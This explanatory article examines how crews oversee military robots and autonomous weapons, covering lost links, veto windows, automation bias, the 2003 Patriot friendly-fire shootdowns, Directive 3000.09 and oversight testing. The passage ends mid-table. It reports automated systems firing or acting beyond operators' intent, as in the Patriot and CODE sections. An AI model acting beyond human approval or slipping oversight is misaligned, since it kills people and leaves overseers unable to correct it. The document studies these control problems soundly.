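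The evidence that operators benefit from such warnings is indirect. In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on remote driving, participants who noticed a change in the delay that they had not been told about seemed more frustrated. This finding is about how people felt, and the stronger argument for showing the age is that a symbol without one is wrong whenever the robot has moved.

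Ideally, the interface would warn the operator before the link fails. In the summer of 2021, Archie Kujawski, an Army radio engineer, said that operators could drive a combat robot until it lost its link and became "orphaned" on the battlefield, according to C4ISRNET's *Better combat robot connectivity among improvements at major US Army network exercise* (2021). His colleagues at the C5ISR Center, which develops the Army's communications equipment, had built a map overlay that coloured the ground green, amber or red for expected signal strength. With it, an operator could see where terrain would block the signal and choose another route. But the overlay based its predictions on terrain and elevation, so a jammer could still cut the link in a green area.

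The same centre had tested radios for combat robots that spring at Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021), the Army's own account, describes how engineers drove the radios on vehicles through urban, open and wooded ground and subjected them to simulated electronic attacks. The official in charge of future capabilities said that directional antennas had proved their value because they strengthen the signal towards friendly forces and block jammers. The account gives no ranges, delays or rates of lost contact. The test also did not assess how well anyone could supervise robots through the radios, as the engineers were still preparing to fit them to the robots for a later trial with soldiers.

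Armies can also carry the signal past an obstacle with a relay, such as a drone above a ridge. This restores the operator's view, but if four robots depend on one relay, its loss disconnects all four. Drones in Ukraine have used fibre-optic cable, which they unreel behind them as they fly. A radio jammer cannot block the cable, so the operator can keep live video and control to the end of the flight. However, each drone needs its own cable, which can snag or break. Cable suits one operator flying one drone by hand, an arrangement that armies were hoping to replace.

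### What the robot does on its own

Whatever the radios can do, the crew needs to settle in advance how each robot behaves when contact fails:

| Behaviour | Tactical danger | Can the operator predict where it is? | Work after contact returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It may sit in the open or block a route | Yes, to within its stopping distance | Restart it and make up lost time |
| Return | It may lead an enemy to the crew or meet friendly vehicles head-on | Fairly well, if it retraces its route | Send it out again, preferably another way |
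| Continue | It may follow a plan that is out of date | Fairly well, until it has to go round something | Check what it did and whether the plan still holds |
| Rejoin its group | The robots may bunch together or follow one that is mistaken | Poorly, if the group can change its plan | Work out what the whole group has done |

These ratings are judgements and depend on the terrain. Stopping is usually the easiest behaviour to supervise, but not when the robot is halfway across a road under fire. A crew can therefore set the behaviour separately for each stretch of a route, and the map should show each setting before the robot leaves.

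For robot 3, the best choice might be to reverse a short distance to the last place where the link worked. If the spur caused the loss, the robot regains contact within seconds. If a jammer caused it, the link may be no better there, and the robot could reverse all the way home in search of a signal. Having the robot reverse at most 50 metres and then stop covers both cases.

Operators can have a lot of work to do when contact returns. If all 12 vehicles stop during jamming and the operator needs 30 seconds to check and restart each one, the last moves off six minutes after the jamming ends. A command that restarts every vehicle whose plan and surroundings have not changed would shorten this delay and free the operator to check the others.

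Aircraft cannot simply stop, but they can circle while they wait for instructions. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, whose drones navigate on their own to a set area and orbit there until told to strike targets the operator has identified. The operator is spared the routine flying, but a human still chooses the targets. The link still has to work when that choice is made, and the drones may well be closest to the enemy's jammers at that moment.

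Robots that depend on one another instead of on the operator can spread a mistake. One article reports that Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours so that each drone can see which one precedes it in the order of targets. According to the article, a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may go ahead of its turn and cause the drones following it to do the same.

### CODE and the missing supervisor

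The Pentagon tested the most ambitious of these behaviours, in which a group carries on with its mission and changes its own plan, in DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. After a human commander gave them objectives, the aircraft searched for and engaged planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences, while communications and GPS were unavailable for extended periods.

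In the final demonstration of DARPA's CODE programme, in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones made four runs against virtual targets and threats. According to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost contact would previously revert to its last programmed mission. The CODE aircraft shared information and adapted to threats as they appeared. DARPA's programme manager said that existing procedures needed at least one operator per aircraft, but with CODE one operator could command several.

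Both accounts come from the agency that funded the work, and neither reports how often the aircraft chose badly. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. The trials are good evidence that a small group can keep working without its operator, but they don't show whether the operator could tell afterwards what the group had done, or would have agreed with it.

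While the link worked, the aircraft were supposed to recommend actions for a supervisor to approve or refuse, according to Air Recognition's *DARPA presents more details on unmanned aircraft equipped with CODE*. Losing the link removes that safeguard, so a crew that approved every action in training and in easy missions could find the aircraft acting without approval during a real electronic attack.

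### Limits set before departure

Onboard autonomy reduces the number of requests that a poor link produces, and it lets a robot do useful work behind a hill. It also lengthens the time when no human can correct a mistake. If a robot stops when it loses contact, the crew cannot correct it during the few seconds it takes to detect the loss and brake. A robot that continues for 10 minutes at 3 metres per second can travel 1,800 metres, and the crew would have to search about 10 square kilometres to be sure of finding it. Better autonomy may make this worse, because a commander who trusts the robot has less reason to keep it within radio range.

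If nobody can correct the robot during the mission, the crew has to make some of the corrections beforehand. Before robot 3 goes behind the spur, they might set these limits:

- Area: the orchard and the track leading to it, but not the road beyond.
- Time: 10 minutes after last contact.
- Actions: it may drive, reverse and record video. It may not fire, or push through a gate.
- At any limit: stop, then wait for contact.

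The last line is easy to forget, but a robot that reaches its time limit halfway across the track needs an instruction either to stop there or to clear the track first.

The limits are only as good as the software that enforces them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, uses fixed-rule checks like those suggested earlier for spoken orders. When learned software proposes an important action, a separate rules engine checks it against hard limits before it can run. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that telling a model to be careful does not limit it, because only a check that can refuse an action controls anything. An older design they draw on goes further by handing control to simpler, proven software whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range. For robot 3, this could be a program that only compares the robot's position with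 the boundary and applies the brakes.

The program that enforces the area limit needs the robot's position, and an enemy who jams the robot's radio may jam GPS as well. Suppose the robot then estimates its position by counting wheel turns, with an error of up to 5 percent of the distance travelled. After 400 metres it could be 20 metres from its calculated position, so it should stop 20 metres short of the boundary. A time limit needs only a clock, so it is a useful backup when the area limit becomes unreliable.

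Neither the area limit nor the time limit accounts for events that the crew can't report to the robot. If a friendly patrol enters the orchard two minutes after contact fails, the robot can be within both limits and still be in the wrong place. The crew can still warn the patrol, because it knows from the limits which ground people should stay out of and for how long. This depends on somebody having passed the limits on to the neighbouring units.

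## Keeping human judgement over weapons when requests come quickly

The limits set for robot 3 did not allow it to fire. A crew that wants its robots to fire must decide who permits a shot and when. Under positive approval, the software proposes a target and waits for a human to approve it. Under management by exception, the weapon fires when a set time runs out unless a human vetoes the shot. Under advance authorisation, a commander sets limits on the area, time and targets before the mission, and the robot fires within them without further approval.

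With an attentive, well-informed and connected operator, the choice matters much less than it does when something goes wrong:

| Arrangement | Operator is busy | Operator is mistaken | Link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive approval | Nothing fires, and a real attacker may get through | A wrong approval releases a wrong shot | Nothing new fires |
| Management by exception | The weapon fires when the time runs out | An error the operator misses goes ahead, and a wrong veto blocks a sound shot | It depends on whether the robot treats silence as consent |
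| Advance authorisation | The weapon fires within its limits | One badly drawn limit can cause many wrong shots | The weapon fires within its limits, and nobody can call it off |

Under management by exception, a robot fires unless the operator vetoes its proposal in time. If a hill blocks the radio link, the operator's silence may mean that they accept the proposal or that they never received it. The robot should therefore start the countdown only when the control station confirms that the proposal is on the screen, and hold fire if no confirmation arrives. It should also check that the link still works when the time runs out, because the hill may have blocked a veto.

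### Three proposals in thirty seconds

Suppose three robots each propose a target at the same moment, and each will fire unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds, the window used in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. A full assessment takes 12 seconds and involves checking the image, the map and the positions of friendly troops. The operator finishes the first assessment after 12 seconds and the second after 24. The third would take until 36, so the third robot fires when its target has been only half assessed.

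Small delays can reduce the number of proposals the operator can fully assess. If a radio call takes up the first 7 of the 30 seconds, the operator can fully assess only one, because the second assessment would end at 31 seconds. A slow link has the same effect if the robot starts the 30-second countdown when it sends the proposal. Once messages take more than 3 seconds each way, the operator has less than the 24 seconds needed for two assessments.

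The station could queue the proposals and start each clock only when the operator opens that proposal. The operator would then finish assessing all three at 36 seconds. If the operator never opens the third, its clock never starts, so in an overload this design works like positive approval.

A 60-second window gives the operator time for five assessments. But unless the operator can release a shot early, every shot waits a full minute, in which a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres. If proposals keep arriving faster than the operator can assess them, a longer window also only delays the first unassessed shot. With a new proposal every 10 seconds, that shot comes after 130 seconds with the 30-second window and after 310 seconds with the 60-second window.

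If the default is no action, the third proposal expires at 30 seconds. No weapon fires without an assessment, but if the third target was a drone about to hit the crew, the system won't stop it. A button that holds all pending shots would let an overloaded operator choose this default, if pressing it takes less thought than assessing a target.

### Accepting what the software proposes

Twelve seconds is enough for a full assessment, but the operator may still reach the wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, even when other information contradicts it. Manzey's fault-diagnosis aid and the drones in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study both misled people in this way.

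Cummings and Mitchell's 2006 strike simulation came closer to a weapons decision, but none of these experiments measured how often trained soldiers approve a wrong strike. Training may not remove the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

The effect on the invented case is large. Suppose the burst of three proposals happens 100 times, one proposal in ten is wrong, and the operator never rejects a sound one. The table compares an operator who catches every wrong proposal after a full assessment with one who accepts half of them, because about half of Manzey's participants followed a wrong diagnosis:

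| Design | Wrong shots, perfect assessor | Wrong shots, assessor who accepts half | Sound shots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second veto | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Queue, or 60-second veto | 0 | 15 | 0, but some come later |
| 30 seconds, then no action | 0 | 10 | 90 |

With a perfect assessor, queueing seems to prevent all the wrong shots that the 30-second veto allows, but with the biased assessor it prevents only a quarter of them. A programme that times its operators but never checks their answers would miss this shortfall.

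A designer could show the operator the image and ask what it is before revealing the software's label. That might produce a more independent judgement, but each assessment would then take longer than 12 seconds. Even one extra second per assessment would leave the operator only 4 seconds to spare after assessing two shots, and a third would still go unassessed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

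During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The manufacturer's description of the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, does not specify how long the operator has to intervene.

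*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the crews' position. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. He had also warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, without success, so he knows the case unusually well and has some stake in it. By his count, the two shootdowns were among only 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles.

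After Patriot shot down the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before it fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed the F-18. Standby was a makeshift way to require human approval in a system designed to allow only a veto, and it left one command to both prepare the launchers and permit them to fire.

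Hawley gives much less detail about the Tornado. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, attributes that loss partly to a power failure in the equipment that identified the aircraft as friendly, which its crew did not know about. It adds that the battery lacked full communications and had about a minute to decide. The post is a weak authority for technical details, so the Tornado column below is less certain than the other:

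| Contribution | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The system took an aircraft for a missile | Interference created a false missile track |
| Interface | Automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement | The same, and "ready" also released the weapon |
| Training | The Army had not prepared crews to oversee automatic operation | The same |
| Crew procedure | The crew acted as it had been trained to | The director did not know or remember which mode the batteries were in, and nobody aborted the missile in flight |

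An Army board of inquiry emphasized the last of these. Hawley reports that it recommended reprimanding the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and failing to see that overseeing automatic fire is a different job from controlling each shot. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help, described that job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

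*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the error to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors during Patriot's development, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. Hawley's history partly supports this. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where tracks are more ambiguous.

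The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but it grew complacent about that mode after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's culture, as well as the software, therefore contributed to the problem, at least in the decision to rely on automatic mode. Returning to semi-automatic mode would not have solved the problem because, as Hawley accepts, ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for direct human control. A narrower change might have been enough in the F-18 case. Separate commands for "prepare" and "permit", with a warning that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready, would have given the director a chance to stop the shot despite the false track.

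### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it sets no minimum veto window or maximum number of weapons per operator. American policy also does not require a human to authorise every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who said in 2021 that it did.

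The directive is more specific about interfaces. Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, for instance because they clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface that sometimes uses "ready" to mean "fire" would be hard to defend under these rules.

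How much review a weapon needs depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. Authorising an attack on a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a specific group, but authorising an attack on any tank of a certain model in the valley does not, because the directive excludes general classes and types of target.

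Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second stage, they must verify that the interfaces, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urges the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent.

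The senior review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging equipment rather than people. Developers would therefore need only the ordinary approvals for a ground robot with a gun that shoots down attacking drones unless the operator vetoes the shot. The weapon would still have to follow the general rules on interfaces and human judgement. It would also have to meet the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which an operator must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On a strict reading, if a station presents three proposals at once and gives the operator time to assess only two, it does not meet that definition for the third unless it has something like the hold button.

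The Department of Defense has changed its rule on lost communications. The 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing contact, not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this clause, but a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails still falls outside the definition of semi-autonomous. The new version also requires all the weapons it covers to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. But an approved autonomous weapon that remains within those limits may carry on, so the crew still has to choose in advance what the weapon will do if the link fails.

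These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Washington Post, as relayed in Russian by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. The 2023 text is the latest version known from that reporting, but it may have been replaced since.

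In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Congress has considered its own rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that one defence bill would write human judgement into law without specifying what it involves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says the House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning.

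Britain uses similar language. Its defence ministry's November 2024 rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context, according to *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove. "Control" seems to be a stricter standard than "judgement", because a commander can exercise judgement hours before a shot that nobody can then stop. Neither phrase settles whether 30 seconds is long enough for a veto.

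An international rule on human judgement over weapons is unlikely soon. According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for humans to check AI-selected targets from a UN draft in September 2026. In November, a UN conference in Geneva gave countries two more years to produce proposals, which may or may not be binding, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

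### Authorised beforehand, or approved in name only

Supporters of faster automated action argue that requiring a human decision at the last moment leaves it until the human has the least time and the link is most likely to fail. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that operators cannot process the volume of data or keep up with the pace that future uncrewed forces will demand, and that people should supervise rather than make each decision. It also recommends that the directive cover the software that assigns targets, so its proposals are not simply for fewer rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that U.S. targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for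 critical operational decisions.

On this view, the commander exercises judgement when setting the limits, with time to consult a map and a lawyer. This reasonably describes a ship or base defending itself against missiles, where the targets are distinctive and a late decision is useless. It fits the orchard less well, because the commander may have authorised fire on armed vehicles there at noon, and ten minutes later a farmer's truck may arrive with a pipe on its roof that could be mistaken for a weapon.

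Critics reply that a person who has to approve shots at machine speed can do little more than sign off on them. The Patriot crews Hawley studied had the authority to stop the system, but they lacked the training to use that authority and had too few points in the process at which to step in. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a military has largely fixed the conditions for meaningful oversight by the time it fields a system. If so, blaming the operator after a mistake does very little to correct the problem.

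The third proposal in the 30-second case should trouble both sides, because the operator has not assessed it, and nobody else has either unless a commander has knowingly authorised that kind of shot. An army that accepts such shots should describe them as authorised in advance and limit them accordingly, rather than count the operator's silence as a human decision.

The best arrangement for a weapon depends partly on the value of a sound shot. In the table, a default of no action prevented 10 wrong shots but lost 90 sound ones. Few commanders would accept that if the 90 were shots at drones diving on the crew. But if the targets were parked trucks that would still be there in five minutes, the delay does little harm and positive approval is the better choice.

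Where operators approve or veto proposals, the army needs to measure what share of the wrong ones they stop when proposals arrive one at a time and when several arrive together. If operators stop nine out of ten wrong proposals that arrive one at a time but only two out of ten in a burst, their approval in a burst is mostly nominal. Where a commander sets limits and authorises fire in advance, the army needs to measure how often the scene changes between the order and the shot. It also needs to show that commander each shot afterwards, with the information available at the time, and count how often the commander would have refused it.

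## Testing whether the crew can oversee the robots

To measure how many wrong proposals a crew stops, testers have to give it some wrong proposals. The same goes for robots that drift off their routes or quietly lose contact, because real faults are too rare and too haphazard to show how often a crew misses them. Planting faults in the field takes vehicles, a range and weeks of soldiers' time, so an army should first find the obvious problems with cheaper tests:

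| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Jobs that nobody has, and deadlines that nobody can meet | A dangerous fault that neither the crew nor the robot can correct in time |
| Workload model | Combinations of tasks likely to overload one person | A predicted overload during an urgent alert that no redesign removes |
| Simulation | How often crews miss rare faults, over many repeats | More missed faults than the agreed limit |
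| Soldier trial in the field | The effects of noise, heat, movement, terrain and real radios | A robot that the crew cannot stop, or clearly more misses than in simulation |
| Monitoring after fielding | Very rare faults, changed habits and the effects of software updates | A dangerous fault that the crew corrected late or not at all |

Before each stage begins, the army should write down what result would make it stop. Brig. Gen. Coffman declared the 2020 experiment at Fort Carson 100 percent successful because officials had learned from it, according to AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*. That is a fair way to describe an early experiment, but the experiment could not have failed by that standard.

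Task analysis needs only a list of tasks and some timings. It is enough to reveal the failure in the earlier example of a robot heading for a friendly position, where the operator needs 31 seconds and has 30. Simulation then lets soldiers try several designs cheaply. Thirty soldiers gave feedback on crew layouts, formations and target recognition in a video-game environment, according to the U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions*.

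Field trials expose problems that a simulator's designers did not think to include. Fakti's *WSJ: Exercises reveal US problems with combat drones* reports that at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, some drones overheated in the sun and lost their video link behind hills, and soldiers left batteries behind because the equipment was too heavy.

Similar ratings in simulation and in the field don't prove that the two settings are equivalent. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found no significant difference in workload or situation awareness between a virtual task and a real one. But the real task required people to move quickly between rooms, while the virtual one required more estimating and predicting, so the ratings may have been similar for different reasons.

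### Predicting overload with IMPRINT

*A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) describes IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), a program the U.S. Army Research Laboratory uses to model workload. An analyst lists the tasks each crew member performs during a mission, their order and length, and the equipment each task requires. The analyst then rates each task's demand on four mental resources: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (the control of movement). IMPRINT combines the ratings of overlapping tasks and recalculates each person's workload whenever a task begins or ends.

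The method is based on Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks performed at the same time compete for limited mental resources. This example uses made-up ratings, and simple addition in place of IMPRINT's own formula:

| Tasks | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a robot | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Finding a grid reference on the map | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
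| Listening to an order | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Driving and listening | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Driving and finding a reference | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Finding a reference and listening | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 21 |

Of the three pairs of tasks, finding a reference while listening has the lowest total workload but the highest cognitive demand. A designer therefore needs to consider both the total and which resources the tasks share.

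In May 2008, the laboratory and the Aberdeen Test Center tried to check IMPRINT's predictions with six soldiers, who formed two three-person crews and played eight missions in a modified computer game. IMPRINT had predicted that communications would overload crew members who had other tasks at the same time. The researchers meant to have the soldiers perform the same combinations of tasks as in the model and compare their workload ratings with its predictions.

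The soldiers rated their workload only when the game paused, on a scale from 1 (nothing to do) to 5 (behind on tasks and losing track of the full picture). The pauses were for a separate study of voice communications, which was the main purpose of the test. Each rating covered a stretch of play in which the soldier had done several tasks, so the researchers could not match the ratings to particular combinations of them.

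The soldiers' mistakes did fit the predictions. The platoon leader missed a grid reference in a voice message because he was looking for a different one on the map. He then gave his platoon the wrong coordinates, and missed another message while working out the right ones. Yet in every mission he reported that his tasks were going well or that he had more than enough time. IMPRINT's estimates of how long messages would take also correlated with the actual times (r = 0.65) and accounted for about 42 percent of the variation. This correlation is useful for modelling radio traffic, but it does not test whether the traffic overloads anyone.

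Mitchell and colleagues recommend that future tests control what each soldier does in each segment of a mission. In one segment, the driver would drive, the crew chief would look for threats and the commander would track the battle. In another, the crew chief would also monitor a robot. Comparing the crew chief's ratings and the number of threats found between the two segments would show the effect of adding the robot. Crews should do the segments in different orders, or practice could hide some of that effect.

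A correct workload prediction can still lead to a bad decision. IMPRINT models predicted that the gunner would have the lowest workload in the crew, but Joyner's experiment showed that giving the gunner a robot could have drawbacks.

### What the usual measures miss

The platoon sergeant in the 2008 test flew a drone on top of his usual duties, and rated his workload as "all tasks going well" in all eight missions. During the seventh, he fell asleep, and the company commander had to tell him that his drone was not on the roadside bomb he had been ordered to watch. In the eighth, he crashed the drone into a tree. He also missed another bomb and a threat in front of his own vehicle during the test. He rated his awareness lower than normal for the seventh mission, but normal again for the eighth.

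Even with the rating, Mitchell and colleagues could not tell whether he had too much to do or too little. Most of his errors came when he was handling the drone along with other tasks, which suggests overload, but his falling asleep suggests he had too little to do.

On the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, as well as their effort, frustration and performance. Researchers often average the six ratings. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people controlling a robot swarm averaged 9.66 on a 21-point scale with a shepherding interface and 11.87 with teleoperation. This is good evidence that they found shepherding less demanding, but an operator may also feel less busy because they have overlooked a robot in trouble.

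Similar average workload ratings can also hide differences in how people supervise. *HORUS* (2025) compared two interfaces for controlling several robots, and the averages were almost identical, at 2.43 and 2.48 out of 5. People using the mixed reality interface reported more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5) but less frustration (1.6 against 2.5). Individual ratings varied a lot, so these differences may be due to chance. Mixed reality users tended to send robots to different areas, while people who had only teleoperation often concentrated on one robot at a time, which is likely to make an operator miss trouble with another.

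Averaging workload across a crew can hide that one member is overworked. In Stevenson's study of vehicle crews, automation significantly reduced the driver's workload but did not change the lookout's, which was higher overall.

Situation-awareness questions test what people know, usually during a pause in a simulation, as in *FleetScape*. In the 2008 test, soldiers were asked how many buildings the ground robot had entered. Someone could answer that correctly without realising that the robot was about to leave its area, so the questions should also cover what will happen next. Pausing gives the crew a rest and a hint about what to watch, and testers can't pause a real vehicle while it is driving down a slope. Individual answers also don't show whether the crew shared what it knew. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that teams of people and autonomous systems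 scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness than all-human teams. It attributes this to poor anticipation and coordination, especially during unexpected events.

Physiological sensors don't require the pauses. The researchers in the 2008 study recorded brain activity, heart signals and skin conductance from two of the soldiers. Chen, Drexler and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, examined small changes in the timing of ground-robot operators' heartbeats. These measurements can show when an operator's state changes, but not which robot the operator has overlooked. In the OFFSET exercise, stress could also be mistaken for physical effort.

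Response times are easy to collect, but their average leaves out the faults a crew never notices. If a crew corrects eight of ten faults after 10 seconds each and misses the other two, its average response time is still 10 seconds. Testers should instead time each fault from when it begins and report the share that the crew corrects before the deadline, which in this example is at most 80 percent. They also have to judge the corrections, because a fast intervention can still be a bad one. In 2008, for example, one crew chief attacked a target without the company commander's permission.

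Completing the mission is even weaker evidence that the crew can oversee the robots. If a robot needs correcting in one mission out of ten, a crew that never looks at its screens will complete the other nine. The problem may grow as robots improve. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teams, describes a concern in the research that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as autonomy increases.

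### Two weeks in simulation and a week of gunnery

The Army's most recent evidence on these questions comes from an Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers took part in a two-week simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the kind planned under the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme, and shared launched effects (small drones released from a larger platform). Humans controlled their opponents. The soldiers adapted quickly and learned to coordinate well, and their workload ratings stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

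The human opponents make this a better test than a scripted exercise, because they can exploit a neglected vehicle. But the stable ratings are hard to interpret. The soldiers may have had capacity to spare, or two weeks of practice may have offset the harder missions. They may also have checked some vehicles less often, as people in Crandall and Cummings's maze did when they had more robots. A count of missed faults would help distinguish these explanations, but Military Times does not report one, nor does it give the workload scores or name the scale. The 13 soldiers also worked in the same formation, so their ratings are not independent.

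Another laboratory study examined autonomous reconnaissance and screening, in which forces watch for an enemy ahead of the main body. According to Military Times, the study identified trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load as subjects for more research. The article gives no measurements from the study, but the need for more research on cognitive load is a reason not to treat the simulation as having settled the question of workload.

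The 2020 gunnery at Fort Carson used real vehicles and live ammunition. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for four robot crews in seven engagements. Each engagement was worth up to 100 points, and crews needed 70 to qualify. Two crews qualified in all seven and another in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

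Despite the generally high scores, the crews did not trust the robots much. On a 7-point trustworthiness scale, robot operators gave them an average of 1.57 and gunners gave them 3.5. The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, partly because the robots were unreliable and slow when driving autonomously. The scores are therefore better evidence that crews could fight with remotely controlled vehicles than that they could supervise autonomous ones. Low trust does not prove poor oversight, though, since an operator who distrusts a robot may watch it more closely.

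The gunners also gave the self-driving software low ratings, although they never used it to control a robot. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners, and conclude that performance scores alone do not fully describe how well such a team works. According to the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, the Army learned from the same experiment that a two-person crew in a fighting vehicle could shoot, move and communicate, but that technology would have to reduce the crew's mental burden during long operations.

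Neither the gunnery evaluation nor the news report on the simulation describes testers planting faults without warning. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA demonstration at Fort Knox in which four ground robots moved and detected targets by themselves, and a human operator approved each engagement. This showed that an operator could approve a shot, but a test of judgement would also need some shots that the operator should refuse. DARPA planned further tests with serving soldiers for December.

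### A demanding trial

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, describes experiments that tested how people respond when machines fail. Some introduced automation failures during missions, and in one, Air Force personnel dealt with cyber-attacks on simulated ground robots. A trial for military crews could add the pressure and tiredness of an actual operation.

Suppose a crew has a commander, a driver and two operators, and controls four unarmed robots. It does the trial once by day, when rested, and once through a 12-hour night after a normal day's work. The crew knows that something may go wrong, but not what or when. A safety officer outside the crew can stop any robot, and the crew fails that event if the officer has to step in. The night might go like this:

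| Hour | What the testers do | What the crew has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leave the crew with little to do | Robot 2 slowly drifts off its route, with no alarm |
| 4 | Send six requests in three minutes, and a call from headquarters | Robot 4 has not confirmed an order to stop |
| 6 | Send ten false target alerts | The eleventh alert shows a real vehicle |
| 8 | Remove one operator without a handover | That operator's last order will take robot 1 into a friendly position |
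| 10 | Jam all four links for four minutes | Robot 3 does not reconnect with the others |
| 11 | Combine requests, false alerts and a weak link, with one operator still missing | Robot 2's position on the map is two minutes old |

The number of requests should match the busiest minutes in the crew's earlier interruption log. Different crews should meet the conditions in different orders so that testers can separate the effects of jamming from those of tiredness. The daytime trial needs different faults of similar difficulty.

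The pass criteria follow the four steps of oversight. The figures are examples, and an army would want stricter ones for armed robots:

| Step | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
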